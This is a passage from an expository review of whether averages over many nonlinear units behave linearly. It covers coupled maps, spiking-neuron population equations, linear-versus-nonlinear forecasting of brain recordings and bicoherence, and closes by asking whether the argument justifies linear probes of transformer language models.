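Weaker coupling can split the population into clusters, with all the units in a cluster sharing the same state. With two clusters, two nonlinear equations determine the average, however many units the clusters contain. The coefficients of these equations depend on the cluster sizes, which depend on the units' initial states. For some settings, two clusters of about equal size alternate between two values. If one cluster grows at the expense of the other, the cycle lengthens to four steps, then eight, and eventually the clusters break up and the motion becomes chaotic. The average of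 the same network can therefore behave very differently from one run to the next.

### Coupling through the average

When the coupling is weaker still, no clusters form and the units seem to move independently. The variance of their average should then fall as 1/N. In simulations from 1990, Kaneko found that the variance falls this way only up to a certain population size, then stays at a small fixed value. Kaneko called this a violation of the law of large numbers. Adding noise to the units made the variance fall with N again, though more slowly than 1/N.

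In *Remarks on the mean field dynamics of networks of chaotic elements*, Kaneko takes the remaining variance as a sign of hidden coherence between the units. Tanzi describes a different explanation from 1994. In the limit of infinitely many units, the distribution of their states can keep changing, in a cycle or in a more complicated way, and the average changes with it. The remaining variance then comes from the movement of the expected value. Simulations supported this explanation, because the fluctuations around the moving value shrank as the population grew. A fluctuating input common to all units can have the same effect without any coupling.

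A histogram of the average may not reveal the problem. According to *Phenomenology of Globally Coupled Map Lattice and its Extension*, the histogram is roughly bell-shaped in the settings where the effect was first reported, though in others it looks more like a trapezoid or has visible peaks. The theorem requires successive averages to be jointly normal, and a bell-shaped histogram cannot establish that.

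A simple model shows how a nonlinear mean is compatible with linear fluctuations. Let each of 10,000 units be either 1 or −1, and let m be their average. At every step, each unit independently becomes 1 with probability (1 + tanh(2m))/2, and −1 otherwise. The expected next average is tanh(2m), a nonlinear function of the present one. The average has two stable values, 0.957 and −0.957, and stays near one of them.

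The average typically deviates from 0.957 by only 0.003. Over that range, tanh(2m) is nearly a straight line with slope 0.17, so the best forecast of the next deviation is 0.17 times the present one. A linear model would therefore fit recordings made at rest. But if a stimulus sets the average to −0.2, the linear model predicts a next value of 0.76, while the true expected value is −0.38, and the population then moves to −0.957.

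The correlation between any two units in this model is about three in a million near the stable value. No experiment could detect it in a pair of neurons, yet the coupling that produces it also gives the population its two stable states. Small correlations therefore do not rule out a nonlinear average. The theorem excludes this model because every unit responds to all the others, however distant.

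Coupling of this kind does not always produce a nonlinear average. If the units' rule is smooth and stretches every small interval of states, and the coupling is weak, the distribution of states quickly settles to a single equilibrium. The violation of the law of large numbers then does not occur, as proved in work that *Stochastically stable globally coupled maps with bistable thermodynamic limit* (2008) summarises. In other cases the average is itself chaotic, which is impossible for a linear system whose state stays bounded. Shibata and Kaneko (1998), in *Collective Chaos*, measured how fast small disturbances of the average grow in a globally coupled population. They found low-dimensional chaos in the average, separate from the chaos of the individual units.

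### Exact equations for spiking neurons

*Macroscopic description for networks of spiking neurons* (Montbrió, Pazó and Roxin, 2015) derives exact nonlinear equations for a whole population of one type of spiking neuron. Each neuron's voltage V changes at the rate V² + I, where I is the input. When the voltage reaches infinity, the neuron fires a spike and its voltage restarts from minus infinity. The input is the sum of a constant that differs between neurons, a shared external current I(t), and the population's firing rate r multiplied by a coupling strength J. The constants follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, centred at η̄ with half-width Δ.

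For infinitely many neurons, the firing rate r and the mean voltage v obey

dr/dt = Δ/π + 2rv

dv/dt = v² + η̄ + Jr + I(t) − π²r².

The square in the single neuron's equation reappears as v² in the population equations, which also contain rv and r². These equations are consistent with the theorem because they describe the population's expected course, which the theorem subtracts. The network also violates the theorem's conditions, both because all neurons are connected and because the idealised voltages have no finite variance.

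With J = 15, η̄ = −5 and Δ = 1, the equations have two stable states, with firing rates of about 0.08 and 1.03 in the model's units. Montbrió and colleagues simulated 10,000 neurons that started in the low state and gave them all an extra current of 3 for 30 time units. The population moved to the high state and stayed there after the current ended. No linear model can reproduce this, because a linear system cannot have two separate stable states. During the transition, the firing rate oscillated with shrinking amplitude as many neurons briefly fired together. These oscillations are weaker evidence of nonlinearity, because a linear model with two variables can also produce them. With other settings and a rapidly oscillating current, both the equations and the simulated neurons became chaotic.

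These equations assume a particular shape for the voltage distribution. *Exact finite-dimensional description for networks of globally coupled spiking neurons* (Pietras, 2022) extended the approach to arbitrary starting conditions and to a kind of heavy-tailed noise. The exact description then needs six variables instead of two.

Noise can remove some forms of nonlinearity. *Macroscopic equations governing noisy spiking neuronal populations* includes calculations for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, a detailed model of the currents through a cell's membrane. Without noise, the function that gives the population's response to its input has two branches, and which one applies depends on the starting state. With enough noise, only one branch remains, but it is still nonlinear.

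### When the long-run average responds linearly

The discussion so far concerns whether a line forecasts the next average. Physicists and climate scientists often ask a different question, which is how the long-run mean of a quantity changes when they slightly alter a parameter of the system. A system has linear response if this mean, plotted against the parameter, has a well-defined slope. Linear response is a version of claim (b) for long-run means, and some chaotic systems lack it. In the logistic map, x(t+1) = a·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), the long-run mean varies so irregularly with a that the plot has no usable slope.

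*Linear response for macroscopic observables in high-dimensional systems* (Wormell and Gottwald, 2019) examines whether averaging over many such units restores linear response. The table gives the results. "In practice" means linear response holds for practical purposes, even where it fails in theory.

| Units on their own | Uncoupled, finite number | Uncoupled, infinite limit | Coupled through the average, finite number | Coupled through the average, infinite limit |
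|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear response | yes | yes | yes | depends on how the average moves |
| No linear response, parameters spread smoothly | in practice | yes | in practice | depends on how the average moves |
| No linear response, only a few parameter values | no | no | in practice | no |

The case in the second row most resembles the linearising effect of averaging. Wormell and Gottwald gave each logistic unit its own value of a, drawn from a smooth distribution between 3.7 and 3.8. The plots for the single units are rough in different places, so their average is smooth. When they allowed only the values 3.72, 3.75 and 3.78, the roughness remained, because even an infinite population is then an average of three rough curves. Smoothly distributed parameters don't always remove the roughness. For a unit with two variables, averaging removed the largest jumps but left the curve about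 as rough as that of a single unit.

The first row is the opposite case, in which the units have linear response but their average does not. The units are identical and stretch every small interval of states, which guarantees linear response when they are uncoupled. Wormell and Gottwald let the average Φ act on all of them through the term tanh(εΦ − 2). When the units are evenly spread, Φ is near 0 and the term is about −0.96, which pushes them all towards one end of their range. This raises Φ and brings the term close to 0, so the units spread out again and Φ falls.

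For ε up to 18.4, the average settles at a fixed value and has linear response. Above that, it cycles, and the cycles double in length as ε grows. Beyond 26.2, the average is chaotic for most values of ε, and its long-run mean changes irregularly with ε, much as a single logistic unit's mean does with a.

A larger population makes this average less linear. With M units, the average fluctuates by about 1/√M, and the coupling feeds these fluctuations back to the units as noise. The noise smooths the plot of the long-run mean, so a finite population can have linear response where the infinite one does not. In the theorem of Ahmed and colleagues, a larger population instead brings the forecast closer to a line.

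Wormell and Gottwald's equation for a large coupled population combines the two kinds of behaviour:

Φ(t) = F(Φ(t−1), Φ(t−2), …) + (normal noise)/√M.

The function F gives the expected average and can be strongly nonlinear. It depends on several past values of the average because these have shaped the present distribution of the units. A small deviation from the expected path evolves by a linear rule whose coefficients are the slopes of F, which change along the path.

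If F is chaotic, this linear rule works only for a limited time. At ε = 30, small deviations grow by about 20 per cent per step (a factor of about e^0.18). In a population of a million units they start at around 0.001, so after about 40 steps they are no longer small.

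## Linear forecasts and surviving nonlinear structure in brain recordings

The theorem's conditions are hard to check in a living brain because nobody can record every neuron or measure how fast all forms of dependence fade with distance. But researchers can test claim (a) by fitting linear and nonlinear models to the same brain recordings and comparing their forecasts. Nozari and colleagues did this with recordings from people at rest.

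### The comparison

Their first data set consists of functional MRI scans of 700 people, with one image every 0.72 seconds and one signal for each of 116 brain regions. They cut each person's four scans into eight segments of 600 images. They fitted every model to seven segments, forecast the eighth, one step at a time, and repeated this until each segment had served as the test. The second data set comes from electrodes inside the skulls of 122 people, with 13 to 175 channels per person and 500 measurements per second. They fitted the models to 8 seconds of recording and tested them on the next 2 seconds.

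The simplest linear model is

y(t) − y(t−1) = W·y(t−1) + e(t),

where y(t) lists the activity of all regions or channels at time t, W is a matrix of weights, and e(t) is the part that the model cannot forecast. Some versions set most of the weights to zero to guard against overfitting. Others used more past values, up to 3 for the scans and 100 for the electrodes. Two further linear models used hidden variables, which in one case stood for the neural activity behind the slow blood response.

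The nonlinear models included a neural mass model, in which each region responds to S-shaped functions of the other regions' activity, and several kinds of deep neural network. Nozari and colleagues also used the two nonlinear predictors from their simulations. One uses separate local linear fits, and the other uses the conditional mean, which is the best possible forecast given enough data.

Linear models that forecast the recorded signals directly from their past values had the highest R² on both data sets. Among the nonlinear models for whole-brain scans, only the one with separate local fits had an R² close to theirs, because the neighbourhoods selected for it were so wide that it became a single linear model. The fastest linear models needed at most about a tenth of the computing time of the fastest nonlinear ones, but the linear model that included the blood response was the slowest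 of all.

The third measure was the whiteness of the residuals, or forecast errors. Residuals are white if errors at different times are uncorrelated. If one error helps to predict the next, the model has missed something. The same linear models came closest to white residuals, but every model failed the test on the scans, and the residuals for the electrodes were further from white. The test relies on correlations between errors, so passing it would not have ruled out nonlinear dependence, such as that between x and x².

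The procedure can find nonlinearity in at least some systems. On simulated data from the Izhikevich neuron, a deep network made better forecasts than the linear models. On a simple chaotic system, a small network's forecasts were almost perfect, while the linear model reached an R² of only about 0.5.

### A forecast of no change

On the electrode data, the zero model already has a median R² above 0.97, because successive measurements are only 2 milliseconds apart and barely differ.

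This leaves little room for improvement. If successive values have correlation ρ, the zero model has an R² of 2ρ − 1. The best linear forecast from the present value alone multiplies that value by ρ and has an R² of ρ². For ρ = 0.985, the two scores are 0.9700 and 0.9702. Nozari and colleagues likewise found that a linear model using only the latest measurement had very little predictive power beyond the zero model. Adding past values improved the forecasts, up to about 100 values, or 0.2 seconds. Adding information from other electrodes made the best model's forecasts worse. The best linear model of these recordings therefore forecasts each channel from its own past and does not describe how the channels affect one another.

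The deep networks' scores should also be compared with the zero model's. One network, a multilayer perceptron, had a median R² of over 0.97 on the electrode data, indistinguishable from the zero model. On the scans its median was about 0.14, worse than the zero model, even though setting its output weights to zero would have made it identical to that model. Nozari and colleagues acknowledge that its training must have fallen short, perhaps for lack of data, and that better training might make some nonlinear models as accurate as the linear ones or more accurate. The network's low score on the scans is therefore weak evidence that the signals are linear.

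### What the comparison rules out

The conditional-mean predictor gives stronger evidence because it does not depend on choosing the right kind of curve. But it needs many examples of similar past values, which are not available for 116 regions at once, so Nozari and colleagues could use it only to forecast one region from one other region in the scans, and one channel from its own past in the electrode data. Linear regression did at least as well in both cases, so any curve in these relations must be too slight to improve the forecasts.

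Pairwise forecasts can miss an interaction completely, however. Suppose regions A and B each take the values 1 and −1 independently at random, and the next value of region C is their product. A and B together determine C exactly, but given only one of them, C is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The best pairwise forecast is therefore a constant, so a linear model does as well as any other pairwise model.

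Only the whole-brain models could have found such an interaction, and they had about 4,200 images per person for 116 regions. In the earlier simulation with 1,000 data points, the nonlinear predictor had already lost its advantage at about 40 inputs. A shortage of data would therefore also produce a tie on the scans. Nozari and colleagues say their result does not rule out a better nonlinear model.

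They also limit the result to brain activity at rest. Their models have no term for stimuli, and they expect demanding tasks to reveal nonlinearity, at least saturation like that in the tanh population.

### Bicoherence

In *The influence of nonlinear resonance on human cortical oscillations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for nonlinearity by testing whether waves of different frequencies in a recording keep a fixed timing relative to each other, rather than by forecasting.

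A linear system can change the size and timing of each wave, but only a nonlinear system creates waves at new frequencies. Squaring a 10 Hz wave, for example, produces a constant and a 20 Hz wave whose phase (its position within its cycle) is always twice that of the original. Two unrelated generators at 10 and 20 Hz could produce the same power at each frequency, but their phases would not keep this relationship.

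The bispectrum measures this coupling:

B(f₁, f₂) = E[X(f₁)·X(f₂)·X*(f₁ + f₂)].

Here X(f) is a complex number that gives the size and phase of the wave at frequency f in one segment of the recording, and the star reverses the sign of the phase. The phase of the product is therefore the phase at f₁ plus the phase at f₂ minus the phase at f₁ + f₂. The products add up if this combination is the same in every segment and cancel if it varies at random. Bicoherence is the bispectrum divided by √(S(f₁)·S(f₂)·S(f₁ + f₂)), where S is the power at each frequency, so that it isn't high just because the waves are strong.

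A linear system can also have a bicoherence above zero if its input is non-Gaussian, for example skewed noise. If the input values are independent over time, a linear system's bicoherence is equally high for all pairs of frequencies, whereas a nonlinear system produces peaks at particular pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore used the median over all pairs to test for non-Gaussian input and the maximum to test for nonlinearity.

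They applied both tests to about a minute of eyes-closed rest per recording. The intracranial data came from 1,771 channels in 106 people with epilepsy, in tissue away from where their seizures started. The scalp data (electroencephalograms, or EEGs) came from 960 healthy people, with 19 electrodes each.

| Result of the tests | Scalp EEG | Intracranial |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian | 14.7% | 25.7% |
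| Linear, non-Gaussian | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Nonlinear, Gaussian | 39.3% | 17.1% |
| Nonlinear, non-Gaussian | 42.3% | 50.9% |
| All nonlinear | 81.6% | 67.9% |

The paper's abstract gives 81.6 and 67.9 per cent as the shares that are nonlinear or non-Gaussian. But in the paper's table those shares are 85.2 and 74.3 per cent, and the abstract's figures are for nonlinearity alone.

The test can also miss nonlinearity. When a sine wave passes through tanh, as in the filtering example, nothing appears at twice its frequency, so the output has no bicoherence. Wang and colleagues showed this with a model fitted to a lopsided brain wave. The original model had a peak of 1.08 on their scale, while a symmetrical version had a peak of only 0.016, even though it was still nonlinear. Some channels in the linear rows may therefore contain tanh-like nonlinearity.

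### Rhythms, background and the scalp

The power spectrum of a brain recording usually has a smooth background and a few peaks, which are rhythms such as the alpha rhythm near 10 Hz at the back of the head. Wang and colleagues fitted both parts to the intracranial data and estimated how much bicoherence each contributed. The rhythms generally passed the threshold for nonlinearity, but the background rarely did. Across channels, the maximum bicoherence of the whole signal correlated at 0.90 with that of the rhythms and at 0.40 with that of the background.

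Wang and colleagues suggest that the background is the sum of many weakly correlated sources whose nonlinearities average out. A scaling calculation for N identical, independent sources supports this. The bispectrum of the sum grows like N, but the denominator of the bicoherence grows like N^(3/2), so the bicoherence shrinks like 1/√N. With 10,000 sources, it is a hundredth of its value for a single source. If the sources move in step, the sum has the same bicoherence as a single source, however many there are. A rhythm is visible in a pooled signal only if many neurons move roughly in step, so nonlinearity should survive averaging in these rhythms.

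However, their way of splitting the signal makes this pattern somewhat more likely. Their model allows the background only one broad bump in the bispectrum but gives every pair of rhythmic peaks its own adjustable height, so a narrow peak almost has to count as rhythmic. The bump's height was also adjustable and came out near zero, which is evidence against broad coupling in the background but not against narrow coupling.

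The scalp figure can be higher without more averaging creating more nonlinearity. Electric currents spread through the tissue and the skull (volume conduction), so one nonlinear source can reach many scalp electrodes. In a simulation of this effect, Wang and colleagues found significant bicoherence in 94.7 per cent of scalp channels but only 30.9 per cent of intracranial ones. Because the 81.6 per cent figure includes some sources many times, it does not estimate how much of the cortex behaves nonlinearly.

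### Whether the two findings conflict

Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the linear view and call it premature to declare linear models superior before anyone has tuned nonlinear models equally well. But they did not compare forecasts or analyse functional MRI. A scan that takes one image every 0.72 seconds cannot follow a 10 Hz rhythm. Nozari and colleagues had also separated the question of which model forecasts better from whether a signal shows any sign of nonlinearity.

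The answers to these questions can differ even in a simple signal such as cos(ωt) + 0.3·cos(2ωt). Its two components are perfectly phase-locked, so its bicoherence is at its maximum. Yet a linear model forecasts it without error from four past values. Each component alone follows the rule x(t) = 2cos(θ)·x(t−1) − x(t−2), where θ is the angle by which it advances between measurements, and the two rules combine into one linear rule with four past values. That rule works equally well for any other relative phase between the components, so it cannot explain why they are locked.

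Irregular signals can show the same difference. Let

x(t) = w(t) + 0.1·w(t−1)·w(t−2),

where the w are independent standard normal values. Successive values of x are uncorrelated, so the best linear forecast has an R² of 0. The best nonlinear forecast, 0.1·w(t−1)·w(t−2), has an R² of only 0.01. But the product x(t)·x(t−1)·x(t−2), which belongs to the same family of statistics as the bispectrum, averages 0.1 instead of 0. A minute of data at 200 measurements per second gives 12,000 values, and the chance error of this average is then about 0.009. The nonlinearity stands out by 11 standard errors.

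In a short recording, a linear model can forecast best even when the system is demonstrably nonlinear, because a flexible model may lose more accuracy by estimating extra weights than it gains from the nonlinear structure. Estimating 100 extra weights from 4,000 measurements, the number in 8 seconds of the electrode data, adds roughly 100/4,000, or 2.5 per cent, to the error variance on new data, which is more than the 1 per cent gained by modelling the nonlinear structure.

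The two papers do conflict over one inference. Nozari and colleagues write that linear brain dynamics would rule out several phenomena, including coupling between frequencies. But Wang and colleagues found such coupling in most of the channels they tested, so the forecasts by Nozari and colleagues cannot justify ruling it out in electrical recordings.

### Forecasting the signal and decoding movement

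A good linear forecast of a neural signal also does not show how the signal relates to behaviour. *Dissociative and prioritized modeling of behaviorally relevant neural dynamics* (Sani, Pesaran and Shanechi, 2024) examines both the forecast and the relation to behaviour in the same recordings. Four monkeys each did a different task: reaching for objects in three dimensions, moving the eyes to targets, moving a cursor with a handle, and moving a cursor in virtual reality with a fingertip. The researchers analysed the smoothed spike counts of neurons in all four monkeys. In three, they also analysed local field potentials, which are electrical signals that pool the activity around an electrode.

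Their model is a recurrent neural network with a hidden state and four parts. One part feeds neural activity into the state, one updates the state, one forecasts the next neural activity from it, and one forecasts the next behaviour. Each part can be linear or nonlinear. To find the best combination, the researchers searched 90 candidate models and hidden states with up to 128 dimensions. They scored the models by the correlation between forecast and actual values in held-out data, across 35 combinations of recording session and test portion for three of the tasks and 15 for the handle task.

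With few dimensions, nonlinear models forecast the neural activity better than linear ones. As the researchers added dimensions, the linear models caught up, for spikes and field potentials alike. But nonlinear models decoded behaviour significantly better in every task and for every type of signal, and adding dimensions did not remove this advantage.

Sani and colleagues then made one part nonlinear at a time. A model that was nonlinear only in the readout of behaviour did almost as well as a fully nonlinear one, and no other model surpassed it on neural activity and behaviour together. Decoding was significantly worse (P ≤ 0.0027) when they fitted a linear model first and added a nonlinear readout afterwards, instead of learning the state and readout together. They conclude that the activity in these cortical areas may be largely linear when described in enough dimensions, with nonlinearity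 entering somewhere between the recorded area and the movement, for example in the muscles.

This conclusion depends on the number of dimensions. *BRAID* (2025), which describes another nonlinear model of neural activity and behaviour, notes that linear models may need more dimensions than nonlinear ones. One reason is that adding variables can make a nonlinear system linear. Suppose x becomes 0.9x at each step and y becomes 0.5y + x². This system is nonlinear in two variables, but adding a third, z = x², makes it linear, because z becomes 0.81z and y becomes 0.5y + z. Sani and colleagues similarly note that extra hidden variables in their own model could move the nonlinearity from the readout into the dynamics. Their evidence favours the simplest description that fits, but does not establish where the nonlinearity is in the brain.

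The raw field potential gained most from nonlinear decoding, although it pools many neurons and averaging might have been expected to make it the most linear signal. In one task it even allowed better decoding than the spikes did. A rhythm can be linearly predictable and still need nonlinear decoding. Suppose a movement's speed depends on the amplitude a of a wave, a·cos(ωt + φ), whose phase φ is random. A linear rule forecasts the wave perfectly from two past values. But at any moment the wave is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the value of a, so no weighted sum of its values can reveal a. Decoding the speed therefore takes a nonlinear operation, such as adding the squares of two values a quarter of a cycle apart, which gives exactly a².

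### Connectivity that changes over time

Many brain models aim to reproduce functional connectivity, the correlations between regions over a whole scan, instead of forecasting the signals. In their review *Dynamic sensitivity analysis*, Vohryzek, Cabral and colleagues (2022) write that linear whole-brain models reproduce functional connectivity successfully, sometimes better than nonlinear ones. But they argue that linear models fall short at reproducing how the correlations change during the scan. Their main evidence is a 2015 comparison in which only the nonlinear models reproduced these changes.

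Reproducing whole-scan correlations is a weak test of a model, because very different systems can produce the same correlations. Suppose that two regions do not affect each other, and each keeps 90 per cent of its own previous value and adds independent noise. In a second system, each region depends on the other's previous value instead of its own. The first region takes −0.9 times the second's previous value, and the second takes 0.9 times the first's, again with independent noise. In both systems, the regions have equal variances and zero correlation at any one moment. Nozari and colleagues show the same problem with larger matrices and give it as a reason to fit the signals themselves.

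Changes in correlation over time are harder for a linear model to reproduce. If two regions have a correlation of 0.8 in the first half of a scan and −0.8 in the second, their correlation over the whole scan is about zero. A linear model with fixed weights and steady noise can match the overall correlation, but not the correlations in the two halves. In a window of 60 independent images, chance would move the model's correlation by only about 0.13. Chance variation is larger in real scans because fMRI signals change slowly, so 60 images contain fewer than 60 independent values. Researchers therefore have to compare the observed changes with those in simulations of the linear model. Even if the observed changes were clearly larger, that would not prove that the weights depend on the state of the brain. The weights could also change over time for some outside reason, and Nozari and colleagues'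 definition counts such a model as linear.

*Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model* (2026) reports a similar result for a model of the whole mouse cortex. Nonlinear neurons and the direction of the anatomical connections together barely improved the model's match to the average organisation of fMRI activity, but they strongly affected its activity over seconds. The model needed both features to develop a richer set of attractors, which are the patterns towards which activity tends to settle. These attractors helped it explain the patterns in individual images.

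### Comparisons since 2023

Several later studies partly agree with the linear result. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* (2025) compared a linear model of how signals spread between regions with a tanh model and an oscillating one, and found consistent results. The conclusions about communication therefore depend little on which of these models is used, but the comparison does not test which one fits brain activity best. *Shifts in brain dynamics and drivers of consciousness state transitions* (2026) uses a linear model but says this does not imply that the brain is intrinsically linear.

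Other studies find nonlinear structure in functional MRI itself. *Networks extracted from nonlinear fMRI connectivity exhibit unique spatial variation* (2024) measured nonlinear relations between brain signals, and some of the resulting networks were more sensitive to a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Such relations can be useful for diagnosis without improving a forecast of the next image. *Dynamical models reveal anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks* (2025) fitted nonlinear models to scans at rest and found several kinds of attractor, whereas a stable linear model can have only a single resting point. The attractors differed reliably between people, which makes them less likely to be accidents of the fitting, but a linear model might still forecast just as well.

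The most direct challenge is *Task-induced topological and geometrical changes in whole-brain dynamics predict cognitive individual differences* (2026). It fitted a nonlinear model, MINDy-X, to scans of 44 people taken on two visits, both at rest and during a memory task. Each of the 88 models was trained on one person's rest and task data from one visit and then used to forecast that person's data from the other. MINDy-X did better than several linear models.

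The result may differ from the earlier comparison because each model here had to cover both rest and a task, while Nozari and colleagues fitted theirs to rest alone. As with the tanh units, the best line may change with the conditions, so a single linear model may not suit both. A nonlinear model can have different slopes in different states, so it might forecast rest and task together better than a linear model, even if the two models would perform equally well on each condition separately.

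## Does the averaging result apply to artificial neural networks?

A large language model has plenty of units to average over, and researchers usually study it through weighted sums of their activity. It is therefore tempting to use the explanation for brain recordings to justify linear probes and surrogates as well. Written out, the argument has four premises:

(1) The average of many weakly dependent nonlinear units evolves linearly.

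(2) A trained network has many units, and they depend on each other only weakly.

(3) Probes and surrogates use averages of this kind.

(4) Whatever is linear at the level of these averages drives the network's behaviour.

If all four premises hold, a linear surrogate should be a faithful model of the network. The theorem by Ahmed and colleagues supports (1) for short-range coupling and dependence that fades fast enough. Premises (2) and (3) determine whether the theorem is relevant to transformers. Premise (4) is a separate question about causes, and there is already some evidence against assuming it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it to the activations.

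### A shared stream without distances

The theorem requires each unit to respond only to neighbours within a fixed distance τ. But an MLP neuron in a transformer responds to a weighted sum of the whole residual stream, and it adds its output back to the stream, where every neuron in every later layer can respond to it. Any τ would have to be the full width of the network, so it would grow with the width instead of staying fixed.

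The averaging result also requires dependence between units to fade with distance, but the neurons of an MLP have no positions. Shuffling them, along with their weights, doesn't change the model's output. Ordering them so that strongly correlated neurons are neighbours might make correlations fall with distance, but the coupling would not become short-range, because each neuron would still take input from the whole residual stream.

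The randomness also has a different source. The theorem assumes that units receive noise and that the noise is nearly independent between distant units. In a transformer, activations vary because the text varies, and all the units process the same text. Their activations could still be nearly independent if the units responded to unrelated aspects of the text, but this would have to be measured.

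Of the systems in the theory, a transformer most resembles a population of units coupled through their average, though a transformer's units share thousands of numbers instead of one. The earlier examples showed that the average of such a population can saturate, oscillate or have two stable states, and nothing about a transformer's architecture prevents the same behavior.

### Correlations between units

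Researchers have measured dependence between the units of trained networks in several ways, but none of the measurements tests the mixing condition itself. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports the most direct measurement. The researchers selected MLP neurons that respond to semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom, and computed the correlation between every pair across a set of labelled sentences. Correlations between neurons with the same role differed only weakly from those between neurons with different roles, although the difference grew with depth.

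Weak correlations between pairs can still add up to strong dependence across a population. The participation ratio, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) uses to count how many directions a representation occupies, captures this better. It is

PR = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, each giving the variance of the activity along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If N directions have equal variance, the ratio is N, and if one direction has all the variance, it is 1.

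The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the units, and their squares add up to the sum of all squared covariances. For N units with equal variance, the ratio is therefore

PR = N / (1 + (N − 1)·r²),

where r² is the mean squared correlation between different units. If the typical correlation is only 0.1, the ratio is 98 for 4,096 units and 100 for a million. No number of additional units can push it above 1/r². So if the ratio stops rising as networks get wider, correlations between units are not fading away.

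*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) reports that the eigenvalues for MLP activations roughly follow a power law, λ_k ∝ k^(−α), with α between about 1.1 and 1.3 in the LLaMA models. If the law held exactly for 10,000 neurons, the participation ratio would be about 29 for α = 1.1 and 11 for α = 1.3. Adding more neurons could raise it to at most 75 and 12, respectively. If the neurons had equal variance, a ratio of 11 to 29 would correspond to a typical correlation between neurons of about 0.2 to 0.3.

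*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) uses a testbed of eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The participation ratio did not rise with the width of the residual stream, at least in the two subspaces studied, which lie close to the model's prediction.

A low ratio can come from a few units with very large variance as well as from correlated units. According to *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a single outlier dimension often dominates the covariance of a language model's activations. This is also a problem for premise (2), because the central limit theorem needs many contributions of comparable size, and a sum dominated by one unit keeps any nonlinearity in that unit.

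A high participation ratio would not settle the question either, because it is computed from covariance, which misses nonlinear dependence. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) found that with increasing depth, the activations as a whole spread over more dimensions, while in five of seven models each point's immediate neighbourhood covered fewer. We would see this if the activations lay on a thin sheet that bends through many dimensions.

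An extreme case is a population of 500 units in which unit k outputs cos(kθ), where θ is one random angle shared by all of them. Every pair of units is uncorrelated and the participation ratio is 500, the maximum, even though θ determines every output. The sum of the outputs has a standard deviation of 15.8, but its distribution is far from normal. The sum lies between −1 and 0 for half of all angles and is 500 at θ = 0. A researcher who checked only the correlations would wrongly conclude that the central limit theorem applied.

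### Correlations between tokens

Tokens do have a natural distance, namely the number of positions between them, so averages over tokens are a better candidate for the theorem than averages over neurons. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how dependence fades along a text. They standardised the activations φ of each layer to have mean zero and a mean squared length of 1, and computed

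c(τ) = E[φ_(T−τ) · φ_T],

the average dot product between the activations at two positions τ tokens apart. In the language model Gemma 2 9B, c(τ) decays more slowly in deeper layers.

Cagnetta and Acevedo explain this with hidden variables, such as topic, that stay the same over long stretches of text. To test this, they trained a small transformer on artificial sentences in which a tree of hidden variables determines the tokens. A variable at the lowest level governs two tokens, one at the next level four, then eight, and so on. In one deep layer, the variables that the transformer kept encoding over long stretches accounted for 55 to 95 per cent of the measured correlation. The hidden variables in pretrained language models are unknown, so they used features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active components. Removing the most persistent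 features lowered the correlations.

In an average over tokens, a slowly changing variable acts like the shared input in the earlier examples. If a topic persists through a whole document, averaging over the document removes the details of individual words but keeps the topic and any nonlinear response to it. Averages in deep layers would need longer texts to become as linear as those in early layers. Attention also lets each token depend on all earlier tokens, so the coupling is not short-range here either.

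### What a probe keeps

Even if (2) were true, (3) would be a problem, because a probe is trained to find the weights that best predict one property, so it does not weight all units equally.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A feature z, equal to 1 or −1, adds 0.1·z to half of them and −0.1·z to the other half. The correlation between any two coordinates is only about 0.01 in size, and the participation ratio is about 2,900, so the layer looks like a good case for premise (2). The feature cancels exactly in the uniform average, leaving only noise.

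A probe learns to flip the sign of the second half. Its output is 0.1·z plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The values cluster around 0.1 and −0.1, each more than six standard deviations from zero, so the probe recovers the feature almost without error. This output is not normally distributed, so the proof that averages evolve linearly does not apply to it.

A probe can make a nonlinearity easier to see. Suppose the feature z takes any value between −2 and 2, and the next layer represents tanh(z) in the same spread-out way. Uniform averages of the two layers would show two unrelated noise signals. Training a probe on each layer would remove most of the noise, and plotting one probe's output against the other's would show the tanh curve. Adding units would sharpen the curve, because each probe averages out the noise and keeps the signal that the units share, whereas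 adding independent units hid the curve.

Surrogates fit premise (3) no better. Those of Nettasinghe and Joseph, for example, are linear because they describe small pushes, and they involve no average over units. Some methods do average over examples. They subtract the mean activation of texts without a property from that of texts with it, and use the difference as a direction. The texts may well be independent, but this only makes the direction more precise and doesn't determine how the network responds along it.

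### Most directions look linear

Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, proved a result that resembles the averaging theorem but requires neither short-range coupling nor distances between units. They showed that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately normal. A projection here is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and "most" is judged by drawing the weights at random, with all directions equally likely.

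For example, the plain sum of the 500 cosine units has a very large spike, but with random weights the sum is usually close to normal, even though one angle still determines it completely. The averaging theorem relies on near-independence of the units to make the sum normal, whereas the result by Diaconis and Freedman relies on the random choice of weights and so applies even to strongly dependent units.

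Hall and Li (1993), in *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data*, turned this into a statement about prediction. Let Z be a random vector whose d coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Pick a direction β at random, observe x = β·Z, and predict the projection y = α·Z on some other direction α. For most β in a high-dimensional space, the mean of y given x is close to

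(α·β)·x,

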